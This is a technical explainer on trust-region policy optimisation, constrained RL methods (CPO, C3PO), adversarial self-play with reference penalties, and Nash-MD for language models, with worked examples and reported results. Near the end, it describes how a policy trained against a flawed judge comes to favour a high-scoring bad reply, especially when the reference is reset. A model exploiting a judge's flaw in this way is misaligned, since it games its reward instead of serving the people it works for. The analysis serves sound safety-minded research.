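*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), the algorithm that trained the original adversarial walker, starts from a lower bound on the new policy's return. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates it as

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\big)$$

where $L_\pi$ is the surrogate's estimate of the return and $C$ is a constant. If the policy stays put, the right-hand side equals the current return. An update that maximises the right-hand side therefore can't make the policy worse.

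The trouble is that $C$ is very large when the discount factor is close to 1, so the guaranteed steps are tiny. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$, and the maximum over states with an average:

$$\max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s))\big] \le \delta$$

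The ratio reweights the recorded actions, so an action that the new policy would take twice as often counts twice as much. In the 2015 experiments, the average limit performed about as well as the maximum. However, those experiments had no adversary. An adversary has a reason to steer the agent towards rarely visited states, where an average limit is loosest.

Achiam and colleagues put the two policies in the opposite order in the divergence. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the bound to language models, notes that the guarantee holds in either order.

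To solve the problem, TRPO approximates the objective by a straight line and the divergence by a quadratic, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains. The step is then

$$\theta' = \theta + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the surrogate's gradient and $H$ is a matrix that measures how fast the divergence grows in each direction. The factor $H^{-1}$ turns the step away from weights that change behaviour sharply, and the square root stretches it until the predicted divergence is exactly $\delta$. Inverting $H$ is too expensive for a large network, so implementations approximate $H^{-1}g$ by an iterative method. They then try the step on the batch and shrink it if it breaks a limit.

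Even this check can let an update exceed the target divergence. OmniSafe's *Constrained Policy Optimization*, from the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows a search that accepts up to 1.5 times the target, so an update with a nominal limit of 0.01 could reach 0.015.

The practical step keeps a guarantee, but a weak one. Achiam and colleagues prove that one exact trust region update can lower the return by at most

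$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $m$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to about $1{,}400\,m$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is empty once $m$ passes about 0.07. The better reason to use trust regions is experimental: as Achiam and colleagues observe, the steps usually do improve the policy steadily.

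### PPO's cheaper substitute

Solving a constrained problem at every update makes TRPO slow on large tasks, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a substitute, PPO, that needs only ordinary gradients. It works with the ratio $r$ between the new and old probabilities of each recorded action, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

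With a clip range $\epsilon$ of 0.2, raising an action's ratio above 1.2 no longer improves the objective if its advantage is positive, and lowering the ratio below 0.8 no longer improves it if the advantage is negative. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximate trust region that takes less computation than TRPO.

The approximation is loose because the same probability ratio can correspond to very different divergences. If an action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its ratio is 1.2 and the divergence of the old policy from the new one is about 0.020. If it rises from 0.01 to 0.012, the ratio is the same, but the divergence is about 0.00018, more than a hundred times smaller. A limit of 0.02 on the divergence would let the rare action rise to about 0.044 in one update. If clipping holds the ratio to 1.2 per update, the action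 needs at least 22 updates to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

The clip can be far too loose for common actions. An action with a probability above 0.833 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Suppose a posture has two actions and the better one has a probability of 0.9. Once that rises to 0.92, the other action's ratio is 0.8 and it stops contributing to the gradient. Raising the better action's probability still increases the objective until that probability reaches 1, where the divergence is infinite. Only the limited number of gradient steps keeps the policy from becoming deterministic.

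This asymmetry may matter for an attacker that has settled on one style of attack. Clipping slows the return of styles that have become rare, but does little to stop the preferred style from replacing the others.

Another gap is that clipping removes the incentive to move further but doesn't block the movement. Suppose a single weight $w$ controls the policy in two postures. The log-odds of bending the knee are $w$ in the first posture and $0.1w$ in the second, and bending is the better action in both. Starting from $w = 0$, the first posture reaches its clipping limit at $w = 0.41$, where its probability of bending is 0.6. The second posture's probability is still 0.51, so its gradient keeps raising $w$ until that probability also reaches 0.6, at $w = 4.05$. By then the first posture's probability is 0.98. Its ratio is nearly 2 and its divergence is 1.35, even though its own gradient has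 been zero since $w = 0.41$.

Real networks use the same weights for every state, so an update meant for one state also changes the policy in others. As the network's internal responses to different states become more alike, this effect grows and the clip controls less of the policy change. OmniSafe has an option to stop early when the measured divergence grows too large, which catches the problem if it shows up in the average divergence. Logging the largest divergence in the batch as well would catch cases that the average misses.

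### Small steps add up

As the walker's forty small changes of gait showed, a limit on each update does not limit the total. For a policy that draws its torque from a bell curve with a fixed spread $\sigma$, moving the average torque by $\Delta$ gives a divergence of

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a move of $0.141\sigma$. Ten such moves in the same direction add up to $1.41\sigma$, a divergence of 1.0 from the starting policy. This is a hundred times the limit on each step, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance.

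If the ten moves had independent random directions, the expected total would be only 0.1. If they formed a circle, it could be close to zero. The log of per-update divergences would look the same in all three cases, so detecting drift also requires measuring the divergence from a saved earlier policy.

### Adding a cost limit to the step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, restricts the same step further so that the new policy also respects a cost limit $d$. It estimates the new policy's cost in the same way as its return, from states that the old policy visited:

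$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d$$

where $A_C$ is the advantage measured in cost. In practice CPO replaces this by a straight line as well. With $c$ for the current cost minus the limit and $b$ for the gradient of the cost, each update solves

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k) \le \delta$$

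For example, a policy might have two weights, with $H$ the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$, so that a step can be at most 0.2 long. Raising either weight by one unit raises the return by 1, and raising the first also raises the cost by 1. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.141, 0.141), which raises the return by 0.283 and the cost by 0.141. If the cost is 0.05 below its limit, CPO steps by (0.05, 0.194) instead, which raises the return by 0.244 and brings the cost to its limit.

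If the cost is 0.3 above its limit, no step of length 0.2 can bring it back. CPO then ignores the return and lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$\theta' = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

In the example, this recovery step is (−0.2, 0), which lowers both the cost and the return by 0.2 and leaves the cost 0.1 above the limit. The next update, (−0.1, 0.173), removes that excess and raises the return by 0.073.

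The bound on violation has the same form as the bound on lost return. The new cost is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, m_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $m_C$ is the cost version of $m$. This is equally loose at common discount factors. It also covers only an exact update from sampled averages without error, while the algorithm relies on straight-line estimates from a finite batch. Achiam and colleagues therefore add a margin: they charge the agent for the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, in addition to the cost of being in one.

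In simulation, CPO violated its constraints much less than its bound allows. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in circles without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Even without the margin, CPO kept the cost close to its limit in all five combinations of agent and task. Adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining violation.

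The CPO experiments also tested TRPO with a fixed penalty on cost instead of a limit. On the four-legged robot's circle task, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced fast policies with enormous costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. Both runs used a trust region, so limiting the update did not remove the need to choose the right coefficient. CPO recalculates its coefficient from scratch at every update, whereas a learned multiplier would add another slowly adapting quantity to the game.

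### Changing the shape of the region

CPO cannot take its ordinary step when no policy in the trust region meets the cost limit. An adversary could cause this between updates by learning a push that raises the cost of a previously acceptable policy. The agent might then spend many updates recovering and few learning its task.

One alternative first improves the return within the trust region and then projects the resulting policy onto the set that satisfies the cost limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) reports results comparable to or better than earlier methods in all its tests. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider projected policies often too cautious to be useful. Their method, FCPO, lets an update break the cost limit but penalises the excess, so the method can always take a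 step.

FCPO kept the average cost below the limit on six of eight tasks, and CPO did so on four. The largest relative difference in return was on the swimmer, where FCPO scored 147 and CPO scored 39. However, the evaluation used models from a single training seed, so the reported spreads come from repeated tests, not repeated training. For one task, the entries for CPO and another method are identical to the second decimal, which suggests a copying error.

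Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) changes what counts as a large step. It adds a barrier term to the divergence, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, write as

$$D_B = x - \ln x - 1, \qquad x = \frac{b - \Delta_C}{b}$$

Here $b$ is how much the cost can still rise before it reaches the limit, and $\Delta_C$ is the rise in cost that the surrogate predicts. If the limit is 25 and the current cost is 15, then $b = 10$. A predicted rise of 5 adds 0.19 to the divergence, a rise of 9 adds 1.40, and a rise of 10 makes it infinite. At a current cost of 23, a rise of 1 adds 0.19. The allowed rise therefore shrinks as the policy approaches the limit. This should prevent the policy from reaching the limit early and getting stuck at a poor solution.

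Central Path PPO (C3PO) applies the idea to PPO by subtracting a penalty from the objective when the predicted rise in cost exceeds a fraction $w$ of the gap between the current cost and the limit. Milosevic and colleagues set $w$ to 0.05. A policy that used its full allowance at every update would close half of the gap in about 14 updates and never reach the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, the penalty applies until the predicted cost is back at the limit, so C3PO does not need a separate recovery step.

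They tested the methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each method for 10 million steps on five seeds. The table gives the average final return, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | C3PO | PPO, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,106 (25.1) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,043 (15.0) | 5,402 (887) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,824 (23.1) | 2,841 (12.1) | 2,458 (13.3) | 6,583 (976) |
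| Humanoid | 5,569 (16.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 5,389 (1.2) | 6,138 (783) |
| Hopper | 1,696 (25.7) | 1,621 (17.7) | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,810 (435) |
| Car, buttons | 1.1 (33.5) | 1.1 (34.0) | 2.3 (53.4) | 18.2 (378) |
| Point, goal | 20.4 (28.2) | 19.3 (23.3) | 23.8 (37.9) | 26.6 (50.7) |
| Racecar, circle | 29.8 (23.1) | 29.5 (20.2) | 25.9 (5.0) | 40.8 (200) |
| Point, push | 0.7 (28.9) | 1.0 (25.3) | 4.5 (20.2) | 0.9 (42.9) |

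C3PO and C-TRPO each stayed under the cost limit on six tasks. CPO did so on three and exceeded the limit by less than 1 on two others. C3PO earned a higher return than CPO on only three tasks, and on two of those it also exceeded the cost limit by more than CPO did. Its only clear success was the pushing task, where it returned 4.5 ± 2.6 against CPO's 0.7 ± 2.9, though both spreads are wide.

Small differences between methods in such tables may be unreliable. Sun and colleagues also ran CPO for 10 million steps on a half-cheetah from the same benchmark suite, with the same cost limit, and got a return of 1,844 instead of 2,824. That difference of 980 is larger than any gap between the three constrained methods in the table's half-cheetah results.

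In the last column, PPO ended far above the cost limit on most tasks, even though it limited its updates on all of them.

### When the opponent moves as well

All the results above come from agents without a learning opponent. If the adversary also trains within a trust region, one definite benefit to the agent is that its surroundings change more slowly. A divergence of 0.01 means the probability of any set of pushes in a given state changes by at most 7 percentage points. The critic therefore has less to relearn after each update, although fifty such updates in one turn could still change the adversary completely.

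The guarantee of improvement fails when both players are learning, because each measures its improvement against an opponent that is about to change. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which each player draws a number from a bell curve and the agent's reward is the product of the two numbers. This is the rotating game from the previous section, with $x$ and $y$ as the averages of the two curves.

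Suppose both spreads stay at 1 and the limit on each update is 0.005. A TRPO step goes to the edge of its region, so it moves each average by exactly 0.1 however small the gradient is, whereas ordinary gradient steps shrink near the equilibrium. If the agent starts at 1.05 and the adversary at 0.05 and both update at once, they complete a circuit of the equilibrium in 54 updates. The agent finishes at 1.45, further out than it began, even though both players stayed within the limit. Cutting the limit to a quarter halves the step. Starting from 1.025 and 0.025, the circuit then takes 94 updates and the agent finishes at 1.225. The players rotate more slowly and spiral outwards less, but they still do not settle.

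Prajapat and colleagues change the direction of the update instead of its size. In their method, CoPO, each player takes into account how its own change interacts with the change its opponent is about to make. For the simple game $f = xy$ with step size $\alpha$, the update works out as

$$x' = \frac{x + \alpha y}{1+\alpha^2}, \qquad y' = \frac{y - \alpha x}{1+\alpha^2}$$

This is the ordinary simultaneous step divided by $1+\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ordinary step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01, and this one divides it by 1.01.

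They also tested two trust-region versions, one with the interaction term (TRCoPO) and one without it (TRGDA). In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, TRGDA diverged to policies that a fixed strategy could exploit, while TRCoPO converged to the equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning for Unified Allocation and Patrolling in Signaling Games with Uncertainty* (2020) later adopted CoPO, also because ordinary updates treat the opponent as stationary.

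The trust region still helped in more complicated games. In a small soccer game where every method converged, TRCoPO beat TRGDA in 85% of matches. When the methods with and without trust regions played each other, TRCoPO came first, followed by CoPO without a trust region, TRGDA and plain gradient updates. The trust region improved the policies both with and without the interaction term, but the interaction term made the larger difference. In a car race, TRCoPO won about 76% of its races against CoPO without a trust region.

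Small steps can be enough for convergence in some games. Prajapat and colleagues found that plain gradient updates converged in a linear-quadratic game when the learning rate was low and became erratic when it was high, but diverged in the product game at every learning rate. The linear-quadratic game penalises each player for its own effort, which helps to pull the player back towards equilibrium, while the product game has no such penalty. A robot's adversary may be closer to one case or the other depending on whether its pushes are penalised, so an effort penalty is worth trying before a more complex update.

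With the interaction term, each batch takes about 1.5 times as much computation, and each player needs access to the other's parameters. Developers have that access when they train both sides in a simulator. They would not have it if they could reach the attacker only through its outputs, and the trust region would then have to work without the interaction term, which stopped the rotation in these tests.

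## Keeping the policy near a reference throughout training

Like CoPO, a penalty for moving away from a reference policy can stop the rotation, but each player needs only its own gradient, not the opponent's parameters. The reference might be the walker's gait before it faced an adversary, or a language model before reinforcement learning. However, training usually settles between the true equilibrium and the reference.

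### How the penalty stops the circling

Take the game $f = xy$ again. This time both players pay a quadratic penalty of strength $t$ for leaving zero. The agent maximises $xy - \tfrac{t}{2}x^2$ and the adversary minimises $xy + \tfrac{t}{2}y^2$. If both take a gradient step of size $s$ at the same moment, they move to

$$x' = (1-st)\,x + s\,y, \qquad y' = (1-st)\,y - s\,x$$

The cross terms cancel as they did before, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

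$$(1-st)^2 + s^2$$

The $s^2$ term comes from the rotation, which always moves the players slightly outwards, and the other term comes from the penalty, which pulls them back in. With $s = 0.1$ and $t = 0.2$, the factor is 0.9704, so the distance falls to about 22% of its starting value after 100 steps. Without the penalty, it would grow by 64%. With $t = 0.04$, the factor is 1.0020, and the distance still grows by about 11% over 100 steps. At this step size, a penalty strength of about 0.05 keeps the distance constant.

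The break-even strength is roughly half the step size, so a penalty that is too weak at one step size can be strong enough at a smaller one. If we keep $t = 0.04$, halve the step to 0.05 and double the number of steps to 200, the distance falls by about 14% instead of growing. Halving the step in the unpenalised game only slowed the growth. So limits on the update and a reference penalty are worth trying together, even when neither is enough alone.

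### Where training settles

In that example the reference sat exactly on the equilibrium, which is unrealistic. Suppose the score is $(x-1)(y-1)$, whose equilibrium is at $(1, 1)$, while the reference is still at $(0, 0)$. The players come to rest when both penalised gradients are zero:

$$y - 1 = t\,x, \qquad x - 1 = -t\,y$$

With $t = 0.2$ this gives $x \approx 0.77$ and $y \approx 1.15$. That point is about 0.28 from the equilibrium, roughly a fifth of the reference's distance of 1.41. A penalty strength of 0.1 would reduce this to about a tenth, but the players would take longer to settle.

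The step size does not appear in these two equations. Smaller steps therefore cost only time, while a stronger penalty also costs accuracy.

It also matters which player is penalised. If only the agent is penalised, the players settle at $x = 1$ and $y = 1.2$. The agent ends up exactly where it should, because an adversary with no penalty would punish any other $x$ without limit, and only the adversary is out of place. If only the adversary is penalised, they settle at $x = 0.8$ and $y = 1$. This favours penalising the agent alone if a team will deploy the agent and discard the adversary. However, the circling then dies out more slowly, with the distance falling to about 61% over 100 steps instead of 22%, and the guarantees below assume that both players are penalised.

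### Magnetic mirror descent

Murphy's example of an update with two KL terms, magnetic mirror descent, comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. They call the reference policy the magnet. When the agent chooses among separate actions, the update has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \Big[\pi_k(a)\;\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\, q(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}$$

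Here $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $\rho$ the magnet, $q(a)$ the value of an action, $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ the step size. The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the magnet, tilted towards high-value actions.

Magnetic mirror descent also has a version for plain numbers, which uses squared distance instead of the divergence. On $f = xy$ with the magnet at zero and $\alpha = \eta$, it gives exactly the CoPO update from the previous section. When the equilibrium is not at zero, CoPO still finds it, but magnetic mirror descent stops short of it, as in the example above.

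Sokota and colleagues prove that the divergence from the solution shrinks by a factor of at least $1 + \eta\alpha$ at every step, provided that

$$\eta \le \frac{\alpha}{L^2}$$

where $L$ measures how sharply the players' gradients change as the players move. In the product game $L$ is 1, and with $\eta = \alpha$ the guaranteed rate is also the actual rate. With no penalty the guarantee disappears.

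The proof assumes exact gradients and a monotone game. A game is monotone when each player's score is linear in its own probabilities, but generally not when the score is written in terms of a neural network's weights. In games with several moves, the proof also requires each policy to be written as the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates each decision separately, and Sokota and colleagues have only experiments for that version. It converged in all four small games they tried, although not at a steady rate.

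The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player balances its expected return against its divergence from the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, better actions get more probability, but even poor ones keep some. Suppose the walker must brace for a push from the left or the right before it knows which is coming. It scores 2 if it braces correctly for a left push, 1 if it braces correctly for a right push, and −1 if it braces for the wrong side. At the Nash equilibrium, it braces for a left push 40% of the time and averages 0.2 whatever the adversary does.

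With a uniform magnet and $\alpha = 1$, the walker converges to bracing left about 49% of the time. An adversary that always pushed from the right would then limit its average reward to 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the walker braces left 41% of the time, and its worst-case average reward is 0.18. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses magnetic mirror descent to train game-playing agents, notes that exploitability never reaches zero with a fixed magnet.

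Convergence is much slower with the weaker penalty. The largest payoff in the bracing game is 2, so the theorem allows a step size of 0.25 with the strong penalty and 0.025 with the weak one. Reducing the divergence from the solution by a factor of 100 takes at most 21 steps with the strong penalty and 1,845 with the weak one. A penalty ten times weaker requires steps ten times smaller and also pulls a tenth as hard, so the maximum number of steps guaranteed by the theorem grows about a hundredfold.

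### Moving the reference

Moving the reference to the point where training settled, then training again, reduces the remaining error. In the game with its equilibrium at $(1, 1)$, the first round ends 0.28 away from the equilibrium, the second 0.054 and the third 0.011. Each new round leaves about a fifth of the previous round's error because the penalty now pulls towards a point much closer to the equilibrium.

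DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself, works in this way. Players of Stratego cannot see which pieces their opponent has placed where. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a loop with three steps:

1. Change the reward so that it includes a charge for leaving the reference, which is random at first.
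2. Train on the changed game until the policy settles.
3. Make that policy the new reference.

For the second step, DeepNash follows the replicator dynamics, a rule under which an action becomes more likely in proportion to how far it beats the policy's average. The paper reports that DeepNash plays at the level of human experts and, in experiments, converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* notes that DeepNash adds the penalty to the reward, in a way that keeps the game zero-sum, while magnetic mirror descent adds it to the update.

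The reference can also trail behind the policy continuously. Sokota and colleagues tried this with

$$\rho_{k+1}(a) \;\propto\; \rho_k(a)^{1-\kappa}\,\pi_{k+1}(a)^{\kappa}$$

and $\kappa = 0.05$, so the magnet covers 5% of its gap to the policy at every step, measured in log-probabilities. On two small poker games, a dice game and a tiny version of the board game Hex, the policies approached a Nash equilibrium. They sometimes did so much faster than when the magnet stayed fixed and the penalty gradually weakened.

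The outcome depends heavily on how often the reference moves. The table gives results for the penalised product game with $s = 0.1$ and $t = 0.2$. Both players start at the reference, one unit from the true equilibrium.

| What the reference does | Distance from the true equilibrium after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 0.19 |
| Jumps to the current policy every 100 steps | 0.005 |
| Jumps every 30 steps | 0.02 |
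| Jumps every 10 steps | 1.6 |
| Covers 5% of the gap at every step | 0.04 |
| Covers 20% of the gap at every step | 1.7 |

A reference that follows the players too closely circles along with them, so the distance between them stays small and the penalty has little effect. One circuit takes about 60 steps here, so moving the reference every 10 steps is far too frequent. But waiting for the players to settle completely wastes steps, because a single round has done nearly all it can by step 100.

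This calculation works because the game is so simple. According to *NashDreamer*, there appears to be no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges when the magnet moves or the penalty fades, so both techniques remain experimental.

### Evidence from games with hidden information

Sokota and colleagues also tested magnetic mirror descent with neural networks, on two games too large for them to compute exploitability exactly. The games were phantom tic-tac-toe and a 3×3 version of Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In both games, players can't see their opponent's pieces. They ran five seeds of each method for 10 million steps, then trained a new opponent against each finished policy. A score of 1 means the new opponent won every game.

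| Policy | Dark Hex | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random moves | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Neural fictitious self-play trains against an average of past opponents. PPO did worse than random play on both games, but this is weaker evidence for the magnet than it looks, because Sokota and colleagues tuned the penalty and step size for their own method and left the other methods at their default settings.

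In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected that tuning explained much of the gap. Several of them had worked on neither method before, but Sokota was also among them, so this is partly a correction from within. They wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games of this kind in under two minutes. They then tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven algorithms on each game, with three seeds per combination, and reran the best five combinations with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

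PPO and phasic policy gradient now performed about as well as magnetic mirror descent. All three policy gradient methods usually beat the alternatives based on best responses or minimising regret. R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash, came close on some games but usually did worse.

The setting that seems to explain the change is the entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy over $n$ actions is

$$H(\pi) = \ln n - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

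so an entropy bonus is the same thing as a penalty for leaving a uniform reference. The best average results came with weights between 0.05 and 0.2. The default weights in seven popular software libraries run from 0 to 0.01, and RLlib, which supplied the PPO of the 2022 comparison, uses 0. That PPO had probably been running with a limit on each update and no reference penalty at all. Once it had both, the special form of magnetic mirror descent gave no clear advantage.

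This is good evidence that the penalty matters in adversarial games and that its usual strength is too low, but weaker evidence on the other questions. The search over entropy weights started from the value that had worked for magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues also warn that four of their five games resemble each other, and that R-NaD might do better with more training or with settings far from its defaults, so we can't conclude that moving the reference is a bad idea. The experiments also didn't include an attacker and a defender with different jobs, since the three policy gradient methods used one network for both sides.

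### A language model that plays against its own past

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) turns ordinary language-model training into a game between two policies. A preference model takes two replies to the same prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Each policy writes a reply, and its score is the probability that its reply wins. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so this game can cycle as rock-paper-scissors does.

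To prevent this, Munos and colleagues charge each policy for its divergence from a fixed reference $\mu$ and credit the same amount to its opponent:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\mu)$$

The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, the kind of solution that magnetic mirror descent finds.

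Their algorithm, Nash mirror descent or Nash-MD, uses the reference a second time. The current policy doesn't play against itself. It plays against a mixture of itself and the reference:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$$

It then takes a step that improves its score against the mixture while staying close to the mixture. With $\eta_k = 2/(\tau(k+2))$, the reference makes up the whole mixture at the first step and only 2% of it at step 98. Munos and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps the last iterate satisfies

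$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\,\|\,\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game. With $\tau = 0.1$, the bound falls to 0.08 after 10,000 steps. With $\tau = 0.01$ it takes a million. The guarantee is about the last iterate, so nobody has to store old copies of a large model and average over them. But it assumes a table with a separate entry for every possible reply, and exact knowledge of the preferences. It also relies on the two sides having the same job, which an attacker and a defender do not.

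The practical version uses a neural network and keeps the reference's share of the opponent mixture at a constant $\beta$. The model plays only against itself at $\beta = 0$ and only against the reference at $\beta = 1$. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries.

| Reference's share of the opponent, $\beta$ | Preference over the self-play model |
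|---|---|
| 0.125 | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 31.0% |
| 1 | 21.1% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that shares from 0.125 to 0.375 work best. But the middle value only ties with self-play, for no obvious reason, so differences of a few points may be noise. The decline beyond 0.5 is much clearer. A model that trains mostly against a weak, fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent and little else. The $\beta = 1$ model won 94% of comparisons with the reference but only 15% against a model trained on an ordinary reward.

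Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose weights were a moving average of the policy's past weights. In their summarisation test, the judge preferred the final policies from two such runs to the self-play policy only 44.5% and 36.2% of the time. In the run with the slower average, the judge preferred the averaged model to the final policy 66% of the time, but in the other run the averaged model had no advantage (48%). Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods separately and say that they did not set out to show which was best. Averaging the weights takes little compute, so it is easy to check whether the averaged model beats the final policy. AdvGame, a method for training attacker and defender language models together, also uses averaged models.

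### Should language models keep the penalty at all?

In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models there is no opponent, so there is no rotation to damp. The penalty has other uses there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and that it carries the model's fluency and its habit of following instructions. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty and $r(y)$ the reward for a reply, the best policy is

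$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Training reweights the replies the reference would already give. If the reference would never write a certain reply, the trained model won't either.

Recent methods differ on whether to include a KL penalty for moving away from the reference. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason, omits it. It keeps a form of PPO's clipping, with separate limits for raising and lowering a probability, which restricts each update but not the total drift. One reason to stay near a reference is that a learned reward model can become unreliable far from the replies it was trained on. *DAPO* avoids most of this problem by scoring answers on whether they are equivalent to a known solution.

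DAPO's overall results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty, because DAPO made four other changes. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, lists these as changes to the clipping, the choice of questions, the treatment of overlong answers and the weight of each token in the loss. *UloRL* also drops the penalty alongside other changes.

ProRL (2025), a method for unusually long training runs, keeps the penalty. Its developers also reset the reference because, they argue, the accumulated divergence can eventually halt training. At a reset, ProRL makes the current model the new reference and clears the optimiser's memory of past gradients. DeepNash also resets its reference, but to find an equilibrium rather than to free a stalled policy. Because ProRL resets the reference and the optimiser together, a recovery after a reset could come from either. No 2026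 experiment yet seems to compare the two approaches with everything else held equal. Such an experiment would need runs with no penalty, a fixed reference and a resetting reference, all from the same starting model, plus a run that resets only the optimiser.

Repeatedly resetting the reference gradually removes its protection of the original model's behaviour, as the formula above shows. Suppose the judge has a flaw, so that one bad reply earns 1 point more than any other, and the original model gives that reply 1% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and a fixed reference, the best policy gives it 2.7% of the time, however long training continues. But if the reference is reset to that policy, the next round of training multiplies the odds of the bad reply by $e$ again. After five rounds the bad reply appears 60% of the time, and after ten more than 99%.

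DAPO's choice to drop the KL penalty may be reasonable when a rule checks the answers and no attacker is trying to exploit the policy. An attacker changes both conditions, since it can make training rotate and it searches for replies that a fallible judge gets wrong.

### Choosing the strength and when to move

A penalty's weight is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\alpha$ by ten. Rudolph and colleagues' range of 0.05 to 0.2 applies to games where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. For a walker whose return is in the hundreds, the same values could be far too weak unless the training code rescales the advantages first. DAPO, for example, divides them by the spread of rewards among the answers to each question.

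A sensible first run uses a penalty strong enough to stop the return from swinging, even if the policy stays too close to the reference. After that the strength can come down until the swings return. At that point it is better to try smaller steps before raising the penalty again, because smaller steps do not move the resting point. Sokota and colleagues lowered both together in their neural network experiments, setting

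$$\alpha = \eta = 0.05\,\sqrt{\frac{10\text{ million}}{n}}$$

after $n$ steps of experience. This gives 0.5 after 100,000 steps, 0.16 after a million and 0.05 at the end.

A steady return shows only that the penalty has damped the circling. To test whether the penalty also makes the policy weaker, researchers can freeze the policy, train a new adversary against it, and repeat the process with a policy trained under a weaker penalty. If the second policy performs better against its new adversary, the reference was limiting the first. If it performs worse, either the circling has returned or the reference was supplying useful behaviour, and the training curve should show which.

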